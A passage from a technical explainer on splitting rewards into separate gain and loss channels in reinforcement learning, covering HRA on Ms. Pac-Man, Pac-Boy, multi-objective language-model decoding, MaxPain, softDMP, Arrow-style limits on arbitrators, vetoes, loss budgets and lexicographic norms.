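| A3C, given object positions | 2,423 | 589 |
| A3C, given raw pixels | 2,168 | 626 |

The human and earlier scores come from other papers. The researchers themselves trained A3C, an actor–critic method, for 800 million frames and HRA for about 150 million.

HRA's designers gave it a great deal of help. They extracted the position of every object from the screen and added a penalty of 1,000 for touching a ghost, which is not part of the game's score. They also built the agent around close to 1,800 small value functions, one for each place it discovered in the game's four mazes. Each function predicts how readily Ms. Pac-Man will reach that place. The agent computes an object's Q-values by multiplying the function for the object's current location by a fixed number, such as 10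 for a pellet or −1,000 for a ghost. Each function covers only about a thousand states, whereas there are about 10⁷⁷ possible combinations of object positions.

The A3C results show that knowing the positions was not enough by itself. But A3C lacked the location functions, the fixed multipliers and HRA's two special exploration heads, so we cannot attribute HRA's score to splitting the reward alone.

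The score is also not evidence for channel-greedy targets, because the location functions evaluate the random policy. The sum is not exactly that policy's value in the real game, because a ghost's Q-values come from the function for its current location, as though it would stay there. The researchers also tried separate discount factors for points and ghosts, and additivity fails when these differ.

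HRA outscored all earlier learning agents in 2017, but learning agents can now do better. *Where It Breaks* (2026) reports that a later agent, Agent57, exceeded the human reference score on all 57 games of the standard Atari set, including Ms. Pac-Man. Human reference scores vary between papers, though. *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025) lists an average human score of 6,951.6 for Ms. Pac-Man, less than half the figure HRA's designers used, and HRA beat both.

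*Where It Breaks* also cautions that high scores do not show that an agent can reliably finish levels or play in a maze it has never encountered. In a separate experiment, for example, HRA reached 999,990 points, the most the game can display, with the help of an extra head. This head memorised the sequence of actions whenever the agent finished a level without losing a life, and such a sequence is useless in a new maze.

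Some of HRA's designers have since returned to consistent targets. For example, Mehdi Fatemi co-wrote *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, in which every channel learns from the action the arbitrator chooses.

### When more training lowered the score

The appendix to the HRA paper describes a problem that the final scores do not show. An early version of the agent quickly reached about 10,000 points and then got worse. Van Seijen and colleagues examined its games and found that it had trouble finishing levels. When only a few pellets remained, the ghost penalties increasingly outweighed the pellet rewards as the agent learned.

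Suppose one step towards the last pellet raises the pellet's location value by 0.1, which a multiplier of 10 turns into a gain of 1 point. If the same step raises a distant ghost's location value by only 0.002, the multiplier of −1,000 turns that into a loss of 2 points, so the agent moves away. Earlier in the level, dozens of pellets might lie in the same direction and outweigh the ghost.

More training probably made the problem worse because the location functions start at zero. At first, only nearby ghosts have any effect. As the agent learns, positive values spread through the maze, and distant ghosts begin to count too. A random walker might run into those ghosts, but Ms. Pac-Man can turn round when they come close.

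The researchers solved the problem by normalising the values. They summed all the heads that produce points, rescaled the result to lie between 0 and 1, and changed the ghost multiplier from −1,000 to −10. If the best action for points now gets 1 and the worst gets 0, the step towards the last pellet gains up to 1 and loses only 0.02, so the agent goes for the pellet. But the best action for points gets 1 whether it leads to one pellet or fifty, so the final sum is no longer the Q-value of any fixed reward, even for a random policy.

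### Pac-Boy

Laroche and colleagues compared different targets in Pac-Boy, their simplified Pac-Man game, rather than in the Ms. Pac-Man experiment. Pac-Boy has an 11 × 11 maze with 76 positions. Each position except the starting one has a 50% chance of holding a fruit, so there are 37.5 fruits on average. Eating a fruit gives a reward of 1, and touching either of two randomly moving ghosts gives −10. The game ends when Pac-Boy has eaten all the fruit, or after 300 steps.

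The full Pac-Boy game has about 10²⁸ states. Each fruit had its own channel, with a table that covered only Pac-Boy's position. Each ghost's channel covered Pac-Boy's position and the ghost's position, for a total of 5,776 states per channel. The arbitrator added up the values of the active channels.

| Policy that the values describe | γ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best for each channel | 0.4 | Near-optimal |
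| Best for each channel | 0.9 | Stalled; barely beat a simple single learner |
| Random | 0.9 | Better than DQN, but rarely ate all the fruit |
| Joint policy, as estimated by each channel | 0.9 | Near-optimal |

With channel-greedy values and γ = 0.9, Pac-Boy went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came too close, then dodged it perfectly. At γ = 0.4, it mostly headed for the nearest fruit, which is a nearly optimal way to clear this maze. It learned slightly faster than the agent with joint-policy values and tended to finish about 20 turns sooner.

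The channel-greedy error did little harm near ghosts. A ghost channel's values are calculated as if Pac-Boy will always make the best escape, and it usually can escape without giving up much fruit. This assumption would be more dangerous in a game where the only route to the fruit led past a ghost.

The random-policy channels had the opposite problem. A random player scores about −80 per game, so it must touch ghosts at least eight times. The ghost channels include these future collisions in their values, although the real Pac-Boy would avoid most of them. When little fruit is left, the predicted collisions outweigh it even if the ghosts are far away, as in Ms. Pac-Man. (One passage of the paper attributes this failure to "empathic" planning, but the context shows that it means "agnostic" planning, which uses random-policy values.)

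Pac-Boy also helps to locate the cause of the excessive caution. Its ghost channels take the ghosts' movements into account, so the channels' sum is the random policy's value, apart from the way a game ends. The agent was still too cautious because the values describe a random policy, which is much clumsier than the agent.

Laroche and colleagues then added random noise to every channel's reward on every turn, with a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.1. The noise affected the channel-greedy agent much more than the agent with joint-policy values, because noise easily hides the value of distant fruit at γ = 0.4. The joint-policy agent, with γ = 0.9, did better even when its noise had 100 times the variance. In Pac-Boy, channel-greedy values with a low discount factor worked well only when the rewards had no added noise.

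### Steering a language model with several values

A similar design is now used for language models, which write text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. A developer may want answers to be both helpful and harmless, and to change the balance between the two without retraining the model. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, make this possible with a separate value function for each objective.

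They start with a fixed *reference model*, which plays the role of the shared policy. For a prompt *x* and an unfinished answer *y*, the value for objective *g* is the expected score of the finished answer if the reference model writes the rest:

$$V_g(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[R_g(x,\text{finished answer})\mid y\big].$$

To learn these values, Son and colleagues had the reference model write complete answers, scored each one on every objective, and trained the value functions to predict the final scores from unfinished answers. To write a new answer, the system samples several candidates for the next block of text, typically 16 candidates of 16 tokens each. It adds the candidate with the largest weighted sum of values, then repeats.

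The values can be added here because, in every prediction, the same reference model writes the rest of the answer. If the value functions are accurate, the sum $\sum_g w_gV_g$ equals the expected weighted score under that model for any fixed weights $w_g$.

However, the sum does not describe the answer the system will produce, because the system will choose again at the next block. Suppose that after opening A the reference model always gives useful advice, worth 10, but half the time adds dangerous details that cost 16. Opening A then has a value of 10 − 8 = 2, while opening B leads to a bland, safe answer worth 4. The system picks B, although after A it could have rejected the dangerous details at the next block and got 10. This is the same problem as in the bridge example, but it is smaller with a competent reference model than with a random walker. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for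 Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) describes such value-guided choices, with a single value function, as one step of policy improvement over the base model.

Son and colleagues also adjust the weights at every block to favour the objective that is doing worst. The sum is exact for each block's weights, but because the weights change between blocks, the complete answer does not maximise any one weighted score. They compared this method with equal weights, using another language model as the judge. An answer won if its weaker side, helpfulness or harmlessness, beat the weaker side of the reference model's answer. The adjusted weights won 59.1% of the time and equal weights won 57.6%, a difference that could easily be chance with about a thousand prompts. In a test with up to ten objectives, the adjusted weights consistently gave a better score on the worst-performing objective, but both methods did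 worse as the number of objectives grew.

Running a separate value model for each objective is slow. *Merge and Guide* (2025) calls the weighted sum of the models' outputs a standard approach and proposes merging their parameters into a single value model. Even if the values are additive, the merged model may not give the same result as the weighted sum, because a neural network's output is generally not linear in its parameters.

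The guarantee also disappears if developers train a separate model for each objective and combine the models' choices. *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) studies systems that raise each model's next-token probabilities to a weight and multiply the results. Multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so this resembles adding values from separate channels, each computed under its own assumption about the future.

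In their example, two models with equal weights write two-token answers. Both give the first token a probability of 3/8 for option 0 and 5/8 for option 1. After option 0, both give each possible second token a probability of ½. After option 1 they disagree, and each gives a probability of 0.9 to a different token. If we combine the probabilities of complete answers, option 1 should come up half the time. Combining them token by token gives 5/8, because the first choice doesn't account for the later disagreement. As with channel-greedy values, the system too often enters the state where its parts disagree.

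Kurennoy and colleagues analyse a correction that generates several complete answers and tends to keep those on which the models disagreed less. In the example, generating one extra answer lowers the probability of option 1 from 5/8 to 17/32. The correction can become impractical for long answers. If an answer consists of many independent repetitions of the example, the number of answers that must be generated grows exponentially with the answer's length.

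## Pairing the best gain with the worst loss

A loss channel can also predict the greatest loss that the agent's later actions could cause. An agent that subtracts this prediction from its gain value is cautious by design. Caution suits an agent that still makes many mistakes, but the greatest possible loss stays the same no matter how well the agent learns to act.

### MaxPain

In *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots*, Elfwing and Seymour argue that best-case predictions, such as those of Q-learning, do not always lead to the safest behaviour. A best-case loss value is calculated as if the agent will avoid every danger it can. At the edge of a cliff, this value is zero as long as one step leads away, even if the agent might still stumble over the edge. Their algorithm, MaxPain, learns a worst-case prediction of losses in parallel with its prediction of gains.

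Fujita, Yagishita and colleagues (2020), in *Computational Characteristics of the Striatal Dopamine System Described by Reinforcement Learning*, set out the two learning targets. With the gain *g* and the loss ℓ as positive amounts, they are

$$g+\gamma_g\,Q_{\text{gain}}(s',a')\qquad\text{and}\qquad \ell+\gamma_\ell\,Q_{\text{loss}}(s',a^{-}).$$

Here $a'$ is the action the agent takes next, as in Sarsa, and $a^{-}$ is the next action with the *lowest* combined value. MaxPain then scales the two predictions and chooses actions by a weighted combination of them. Fujita and colleagues' version omits the scaling and subtracts the loss value from the gain value.

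Wang and Uchibe define the loss target slightly differently, as the largest loss value of any next action. The two versions usually agree, but they differ if, for example, the last choice is between an action with a gain of 20 and a loss of 15, and another with no gain and a loss of 10. The agent takes the first and nets 5. The second has the lower combined value, so in the other version the loss channel passes back 10 while the gain channel passes back 20. The difference is 10, which overestimates the actual net of 5. Only the version that takes the largest loss is certain never to overestimate, and the rest of this section uses it.

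MaxPain takes the worst case over the agent's own later actions but still averages over chance events. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) also reviews methods that guard against the worst plausible model of the environment.

Elfwing and Seymour tested MaxPain in a grid world and in a delayed version of mountain car, a standard task in which a weak car must roll back and forth in a valley to build up speed. MaxPain substantially improved early exploration and learning, and the agent behaved much more safely.

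### A maze with painful walls

*Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* (Wang and Uchibe, 2024) uses a simpler experiment to show where the safety comes from. In a 9 × 9 maze, hitting a wall gives a loss of 0.1, and nothing else brings any gain or loss. The agent can move in four directions or stop, and γ is 0.9. Wang and Uchibe computed the value of every cell twice, once for the least loss and once for the greatest.

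The least loss is 0 everywhere, because the agent can always stop. The greatest loss depends on the distance to the nearest wall. Beside a wall, it is 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, because the agent could hit the wall on every step. It falls to 0.9 one step further away and 0.81 two steps further away. The worst-case channel therefore assigns lower losses to cells further from the walls, while the best-case channel only distinguishes a collision on the next step from no collision.

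Wang and Uchibe also had agents learn these values by trial and error. The agent with best-case values wandered at random throughout, since every action that avoids a wall has the same value. The agent with worst-case values soon settled in two safe cells and lost less. This was a single run, but the result makes sense because a random move in the middle of a corridor does no harm.

Staying put was sensible in this maze because there was nothing to gain. Now suppose the goal is worth 1 and the agent is in one of the safest cells, *d* steps away, with a slightly less safe cell next on its route. Moving there instead of staying raises the predicted loss from 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. It also raises the gain value by $0.1\times0.9^{d-1}$, because staying would delay the goal by one turn. When the goal is four steps away, the move adds 0.073 to the gain and 0.081 to the loss, so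 an agent that subtracts the loss from the gain stays. It also stays at any greater distance, although it could walk to the goal without touching a wall.

### Where the worst case is right

The worst-case rule does stop the animal from waiting for ever in front of the hedge. The greatest loss after waiting is the loss from crossing one step later, so waiting scores 9 − 2.7 = 6.3, crossing scores 7, and the animal crosses. Both channels now describe the same behaviour, because the action that brings the most gain also brings the most loss.

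But gains and losses often come from different actions. At the three doors, this makes the rule reject the worthwhile door B along with door A. If the gain channel learns by Sarsa, as in MaxPain, door A's value falls further, from −10 to −30. The gain value is then based on the agent retreating, while the loss value is still based on it pressing on.

An agent that overvalues door A goes in and suffers the loss, but an agent that undervalues door B stays out and never learns that it would have stepped carefully.

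### Softening the maximum and the minimum

Wang and Uchibe's 2024 method, softDMP, replaces the hard maximum and minimum with an adjustable average. Write losses as negative rewards again. For a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, the average is

$$M_\eta(Q)=\frac{1}{\eta}\log\Big(\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a}e^{\eta Q(s,a)}\Big).$$

A large positive η gives nearly the maximum, a large negative η gives nearly the minimum, and as η approaches 0 the result approaches the plain mean. The gain channel uses a positive η and the loss channel a negative one.

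Behind door B, where the careful step gains 10 and the careless one loses 20, the two channels pass back these values:

| η for gains, η for losses | Gain | Loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞, −∞ | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| 0.1, −0.1 | 6.2 | 14.3 | −8.1 |
| 0, 0 | 5 | 10 | −5 |

At zero, the gain and loss values are those of the random policy, which takes a careless step half the time. These values add exactly. Softening therefore reduces the mismatch between the channels by making both describe a more careless agent, and door B still looks worse than door C.

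In simulated robot mazes, the reward for reaching the goal was 5 and the penalty for each collision was 0.5. Averaged over five trials per maze, softDMP generally had shorter paths and fewer collisions than the hard version. With separate stores of experience for the two channels, its best η was 1,000 in two mazes and 100 in the third. An η of 1,000 is barely soft, because with the robot's five actions the soft maximum can be at most log(5)/1,000 ≈ 0.0016 below the hard one. The softness probably mattered most early in training, when all the estimates were nearly equal.

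A standard agent with one value function, trained with the plain mean, also avoided collisions well in two of the three mazes. An agent can therefore become cautious without a separate loss channel if its values account for clumsy behaviour later.

To learn the greatest loss, any worst-case channel needs experience of painful actions, but the agent chooses actions that avoid pain. SoftDMP therefore uses separate stores to send the loss channel more of the experience that a pain-seeking policy would have produced. This helps the channel learn its target, but the target still describes behaviour the agent avoids.

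### Making each policy the other's prior

The 2026 method of Wang and Uchibe lets the channels influence each other while they learn. It maintains a goal-seeking policy $\pi^{+}$ and a pain-avoiding policy, written here as $\pi^{\text{av}}$. Each policy serves as the other's *prior*, a reference policy that it pays a penalty for departing from. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If both channels use the same strength η > 0, the policies are

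$$\pi^{+}(a\mid s)\propto\pi^{\text{av}}(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta Q^{+}(s,a)},\qquad \pi^{\text{av}}(a\mid s)\propto\pi^{+}(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta Q^{-}(s,a)},$$

where $Q^{+}$ is the gain value and $Q^{-}$ is the loss value, written as a negative number. The learning targets are

$$r^{+}+\frac{\gamma}{\eta}\log\sum_{a'}\pi^{\text{av}}(a'\mid s')\,e^{\eta Q^{+}(s',a')},$$

$$r^{-}-\frac{\gamma}{\eta}\log\sum_{a'}\pi^{+}(a'\mid s')\,e^{-\eta Q^{-}(s',a')}.$$

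The gain target is still weighted towards the most rewarding next action, but gives little weight to actions that the pain-avoiding policy rarely takes. The loss target is likewise weighted towards the most painful action, but gives little weight to actions that the goal-seeking policy rarely takes. A smaller η strengthens the coupling.

This coupling can restore additivity. Suppose the values stay fixed while the agent recomputes each policy from the other. Each full round multiplies an action's weight by $e^{\eta(Q^{+}+Q^{-})}$, and the exponent contains the summed value that an arbitrator would use. Both policies therefore concentrate on the action with the best sum. Behind door B, with η = 0.1 and policies that start out uniform, the channels pass back these values:

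| Rounds | Gain | Loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2 | 14.3 | −8.1 |
| 1 | 9.7 | 10.0 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| 3 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 9.9 |

The difference approaches the true value of 10, and after two rounds the agent would choose door B. In the limit, both channels learn from the jointly greedy action, as in decomposed reward Q-learning.

However, the policies may concentrate before the values are right. Wang and Uchibe found this in a grid world with a reward of 1 for the goal and a penalty of 0.1 for collisions. With η = 1,000, the policies became overconfident early, values for collisions failed to spread, and the agent took risky shortcuts. To counter this, they mix each prior with a uniform policy, giving the uniform policy a share ε. Over five runs, shares of 0.3 and 0.6 gave a better balance between short paths and few collisions.

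But the uniform share also brings back the mismatch. Behind door B, with η = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the values settle over repeated rounds at a gain of 8.8 and a loss of 8.2. Door B then scores 0.6, and the agent opens door C. With η = 1,000, the values return to within 0.002 of 10 and 20, as if the channels were not coupled, because even a small probability of the careless step brings its loss into the target.

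The robot experiments used η = 1,000 and ε = 0.6. With five actions, each soft maximum or minimum is then within log(5/0.6)/1,000 ≈ 0.002 of the hard one. At γ = 0.9 these differences add up to at most about 0.02, which is small compared with the goal reward of 5 and the collision penalty of 0.5. After learning, the gain channel therefore predicted almost the best case and the loss channel almost the worst.

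Averaged over five runs in each of three mazes, the coupled method's path lengths were competitive with softDMP's and its collision rates were steadier, though it learned slightly more slowly at first. Tuning may explain part of this. Wang and Uchibe tuned η and ε for the coupled method but ran softDMP at η = 10,000, which their 2024 paper does not list as the best setting for any of the mazes. Neither robot study tests the plain difference of the two values either, because at each moment the robot followed whichever side, goal-seeking or pain-avoiding, had the larger value.

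Wang and Uchibe point out that their method remains off-policy, because each channel's target uses a companion policy rather than the policy that controls the robot. Coupling can make the two assumed futures agree, but the form of coupling that worked best in the robot mazes barely did so.

### How pessimistic to be, and for how long

There is a good case for pessimism early in learning, when the joint policy is unreliable. Mahajan and Seymour point out that some mistakes, such as a severe injury, can prevent any further learning. In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025) suggest that a separate punishment system could set a limit on losses that the agent must not cross during early learning. MaxPain does not enforce such a limit, and it has to experience losses before it can predict them.

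Pessimism need not assume the worst at every step. Mahajan and Seymour describe *β-pessimistic Q-learning*, which uses a single value function and values the next state at

$$(1-\beta)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')+\beta\min_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

This is the value for an agent that takes its best action with probability 1 − β and its worst with probability β. If a designer splits the reward but makes both channels use these same two actions with these same probabilities, the channels' values add exactly. Door B then has a gain of 10(1 − β) and a loss of 20β, for a total of 10 − 30β. The agent prefers door B to door C when β is below 7/30, or about 23%. An agent that actually takes its worst action more often than that should avoid door B.

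MaxPain's loss value does not depend on the agent's skill in this way. Suppose an agent faces five forks in a row. At each one it can leave safely or take a wrong turn to the next, and the fifth wrong turn causes a loss of 100. With γ = 0.9, the greatest discounted loss from the first fork is 0.9⁴ × 100 ≈ 66, but an agent that takes the wrong turn one time in ten has an expected discounted loss of less than 0.001. Mahajan and Seymour describe how strong pessimism about future avoidance spreads fear to situations far from the threat, an effect researchers have used to model anxiety.

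An on-policy loss estimate would fall from the larger figure towards the smaller one as the agent improved. But if dangerous actions are rare and each one moves the estimate only a little, it changes too slowly to protect a beginner. A designer could start with a high β and lower it as the agent's measured rate of mistakes falls. *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines* (Mahajan, 2025) proposes a related scheme, in which uncertainty about outcomes controls how strongly learned fear affects behaviour.

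An agent can also learn safely without worst-case values. Fujita and colleagues tested a network that applied what it learned at one position to nearby positions, in a grid world with painful walls and two goals. It used Sarsa's learning target, which is based on the actions the agent actually takes rather than the worst possible ones. Early in training, it approached rewards faster and avoided walls better than plain Sarsa or MaxPain, which both used tables and had to learn about each position separately.

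Lowering β on schedule requires evidence that the agent has become competent, and caution can prevent the agent from producing that evidence. At β = 0.3, door B scores 1 and the agent opens door C, so it never practises the choice behind door B. It may make mistakes less often elsewhere, but that is weak evidence of how often it would step carelessly behind door B. The designer has to let it practise somewhere that a careless step does little harm.

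## How the arbitrator weighs a gain against a loss

The arbitrator can subtract a predicted loss from a predicted gain only if both are measured in the same unit. If the designer measured losses in smaller units than gains, losses get too much weight, and the agent can be too cautious even when its loss predictions are accurate. Computing both values for the same future does not correct this.

### A change of units

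In the earlier example of the hedge with a gap, the gain and loss values are 9 and 4 for pushing through, 8 and 1 for using the gap, and 0 and 0 for going home. The animal has no real choices left after any of these actions, so both channels' values are based on the same future. We can now multiply every loss by a constant *w*.

| *w* | Push through | Use the gap | Go home | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
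| 0.1 | 8.6 | 7.9 | 0 | Push through |
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 0 | Use the gap |
| 10 | −31 | −2 | 0 | Go home |

The loss channel is equally accurate in all three rows and ranks the actions the same way each time, but the choice changes when *w* passes one third and again when it passes 8. The two channels therefore need a common unit before they are summed. Multiplying both by the same constant would not change the choice. Neither would adding the same amount to one channel's values for every action in a state, so the channels don't need a common zero.

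*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) describes the same problem for an agent that weighs several moral theories. If one theory's values are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", the second theory gets far too much weight.

The channels also need a common discount factor. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) proves that no way of combining objectives satisfies its four axioms if the objectives may discount the future differently. The proof leads to an equation of the form $w_i\gamma_i=w_i\gamma$, so any channel with a non-zero weight must have the same discount factor as the combined objective. According to the paper, earlier work on merging tasks assumed equal discounting without justification.

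### Five conditions that no arbitrator can meet

A designer might hope for an arbitrator that works whatever units the channels use. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, showed that no arbitrator can do this and also meet four other reasonable conditions. They treated the agent as a society of channels and applied a theorem about collective decisions by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Simpkins and Isbell list the conditions, which amount to the following:

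- Universality: the arbitrator can handle any set of channels.
- Unanimity: if every channel ranks action A above action B, so does the arbitrator.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the arbitrator's ranking of A and B does not depend on any other action.
- Scale invariance: rescaling one channel's values does not change the choice.
- Non-dictatorship: no single channel always gets its way.

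With three or more actions, no arbitrator meets all five. (Arrow's original version of 1950, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out, had two other conditions in place of unanimity.)

The proof for a gain channel and a loss channel requires that rescaling include shifting a channel's zero point as well as changing its unit. For example, dividing by 10 and adding 2 turns values of 10 and 0 for two actions into 3 and 2, which changes the gap between them but keeps their order. When the arbitrator compares two actions, it can therefore use only the order in which each channel ranks them.

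Suppose the gain channel ranks A above B, the loss channel ranks B above A, and the arbitrator follows the gain channel. Now add an action C that both channels rank below B, but that the loss channel ranks above A. The arbitrator still ranks A above B, and it ranks B above C because both channels do, so it must rank A above C even though the loss channel ranks C above A. The gain channel therefore decides between A and C too, and repeating the step with other actions extends this to every pair. If the arbitrator had followed the loss channel at the start, the loss channel would be the dictator instead. Ranking A and B as tied doesn't avoid the problem, because A would still rank above C.

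The zero point matters in this proof. If all gains and losses are positive and only their units are unknown, the arbitrator can choose the action with the highest ratio of gain to loss, which meets the other conditions. But the ratio is a poor guide because it ranks a gain of 1 with a loss of 0.1 above a gain of 100 with a loss of 20.

A plain sum meets every condition except scale invariance. A designer can restore scale invariance by rescaling each channel's values to run from 0 to 1 in every state, much as the designers of the Ms. Pac-Man agent did for points, but the choice then depends on irrelevant actions. At the hedge, the rescaled gain minus the rescaled loss is 0 for pushing through, 0.64 for the gap and 0 for going home. Adding a pit with a loss of 40 and no gain stretches the loss scale, so the thorns count for only 0.1 instead of 1. Pushing through then scores 0.90 and the gap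 0.86, so the animal switches from the gap to the thorns, even though it would never enter the pit.

### Why the theorem does not apply to one known reward

If the channels split a single known reward, they already share a unit. A designer who gives a meal 10 and the thorns −4 has decided that the meal is worth 2.5 times as much as avoiding the thorns. Multiplying only the losses by 10 would define a different task, in which the agent should behave differently. Scale invariance is therefore undesirable here, and without it the theorem does not apply.

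Economists have looked for a similar way around Arrow's theorem. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising route is to use richer information, including comparisons between people. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, cautions that even with such comparisons, the available rules must ignore a range of questions about distribution. That objection is serious when the parties are people, but it doesn't apply to an agent's gain and loss channels, because nobody is treated unfairly if the loss channel is usually outweighed.

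The problem recurs when the channels come from different programmers, or when their rewards come from different people. According to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), if a single reward can express a combination of several objectives at all, its returns must be a linear combination of the objectives' returns. This result does not determine the weights, so the designer has to choose them. The paper compares the result with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about combining individual preferences into a social one.

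### An arbitrator with a reward of its own

Researchers have long looked for alternatives to hand-set weights. Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, compared eight ways of choosing an action by learning. Bhat and colleagues argued for a "benevolent dictator", a special module that makes the choice, but did not specify how. Simpkins and Isbell supplied an algorithm, Arbi-Q, in which the arbitrator learns which channel to pick in each state, and the agent takes that channel's preferred action. The arbitrator learns from a separate reward, which the designer writes for the agent as a whole.

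Simpkins and Isbell tested Arbi-Q on a rabbit that looks for food and avoids a wolf. The food channel received 1 for eating and −0.1 for any other step, while the wolf channel received −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for any other step. The arbitrator received 1 for food, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. To imitate a channel written by another programmer, they then multiplied the wolf channel's rewards by 10. After this change, the agent that added Q-values settled at a lower score. Arbi-Q scored about as well as the additive agent had with matching scales, and the change of scale did not hurt its performance.

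This robustness arises because the arbitrator uses only each channel's preferred action, which stays the same when all of that channel's rewards are multiplied by 10. For the same reason, Arbi-Q did equally well whether its channels learned by Sarsa or by Q-learning. The arbitrator learns what happens after it picks a channel, so its own values describe the joint policy even when the channels' values do not.

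The comparison slightly favored Arbi-Q, because its reward was also the score Simpkins and Isbell used to judge both agents. A designer who can write that reward could also give it to a single learner, without using channels. Arbi-Q's remaining advantage is a smaller table. Its arbitrator needs a value for each state and channel instead of each state and action, so with two channels and four actions its table is half the size of a single learner's. Like other methods that choose among recommendations, Arbi-Q could never use the gap in the hedge, because neither channel ranks the gap first.

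### A veto on losses

Some losses may be unacceptable however large the gain. Under a *veto*, the arbitrator removes every action after which the agent can no longer avoid such a loss, then picks the remaining action with the highest gain value. A designer can also add up the gains and losses that are comparable and use a veto for the rest.

For this purpose the loss channel should learn the least possible loss,

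$$L^{*}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell+\gamma\min_{a'}L^{*}(s',a')\Big].$$

Suppose this is zero for some action. Neither term inside the brackets can be negative, so the action brings no immediate loss, and every state it can lead to offers at least one action whose least loss is also zero. The same argument applies to any such action the agent takes there. So an agent that starts in a state with a permitted action and applies the veto at every step never suffers a loss.

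Channel-greedy loss values therefore suit a veto, although they are wrong for subtraction. The value of zero for waiting at the hedge is correct if the animal never crosses, and the veto prevents it from crossing. The loss values of forbidden actions may be too low, but this does no harm because the agent does not take those actions.

*Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* expresses a veto as a sum. Each higher-priority channel adds zero for a permitted action and −∞ for a forbidden one, so the choice among permitted actions depends only on the lowest-priority channel's values.

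A zero-loss veto is useless where every action carries some risk, however small, because it leaves the agent nothing to choose from.

### Why the gains have to be relearned

The gain channel's values cannot remain channel-greedy under a veto. Suppose the animal at the hedge can also take a safe detour to a smaller meal worth 5. As before, crossing brings a gain of 10 and a loss of 3, and γ is 0.9.

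| Action | Least loss | Gain, any later action | Gain, permitted later actions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 3 (forbidden) | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Detour | 0 | 5 | 5 |

With the values in the third column, the animal waits beside the hedge forever. The 9 is calculated as if the animal will cross on the next step, but the veto prevents this. The animal ignores the detour and gets nothing.

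Restricting the maximum in the learning target to the permitted actions fixes the problem. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the animal takes the detour. If the animal starts from the wrong values and each update replaces the old value with the learning target, the value of waiting falls to about 4.8 after six waits, and the animal leaves.

*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (2020) uses this restricted target and illustrates it with a small example. An agent that ignores the safety rule takes a path through an unsafe state to a reward of 3. If a safety check removes the unsafe action only when the agent is about to take it, the agent is already committed to that path and can get only 1. With the restricted target, the agent learns early enough that this path is worth less, and takes another path to a reward of 2.

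The restricted target is the rule from Q-decomposition applied to one channel: the gain channel learns from the action that the arbitrator will pick.

### Spending a loss budget

A designer may instead want to allow a limited total loss. Suppose the limit is 3, without discounting, and the route to a meal has five shortcuts. Each shortcut brings a loss of 2 and can be avoided by taking a slower path with no loss. If the arbitrator removes only actions whose least loss exceeds 3, it permits every shortcut, because each one's least loss is 2 if the agent takes the slower paths from then on. An agent that always prefers the faster path therefore takes all five shortcuts and loses 10, which exceeds the limit.

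The arbitrator can prevent this by subtracting past losses from the budget. After the first shortcut only 1 is left, so it forbids the second. Where nothing depends on chance, least-loss values and a running budget keep the total within the limit. But the best action now depends on the remaining budget, so that budget becomes part of the state, and the agent has to learn separate gain values for each amount.

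A budget for expected loss can still allow a large actual loss. An action with a one-in-ten chance of losing 20 has an expected loss of 2, so it passes a budget of 3, but one time in ten it loses 20.

### Norms before reward

If every action carries some loss, the arbitrator can keep those with the least and use gains to choose among them. This is called *lexicographic* choice, after the way dictionaries order words by their first letter and use the second only to break ties. It meets the other conditions in Bhat and colleagues' list but makes the loss channel a dictator. At the hedge with the gap, the animal would go home to avoid a loss of 1, however good the meal.

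Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (March 2026), describes an agent of this kind. After each step, a supervising program judges whether the agent has broken a norm, allowing for exceptions that different stakeholders would accept. The agent learns $Q_V$ from these violations, each counted as −1, and $Q_R$ from the ordinary reward. It keeps only the actions with the highest $Q_V$ and from these picks the one with the highest $Q_R$. In one example, a taxi can stop on the road for a customer, for a reward value of 100, or drive on at 30, 50 or 70 km/h, for 40, 60 or 80. Stopping and driving at 70 each break a norm, so the taxi drives at 50.

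Alcaraz prefers this to a penalty because a large enough reward could outweigh any fixed penalty. In a finite task with bounded rewards and discounting, some penalty is large enough to produce the same best policy, but the designer has to know how large it must be. At the gap, for example, *w* has to exceed 8. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* shows that a single reward cannot in general express lexicographic priorities over all policies.

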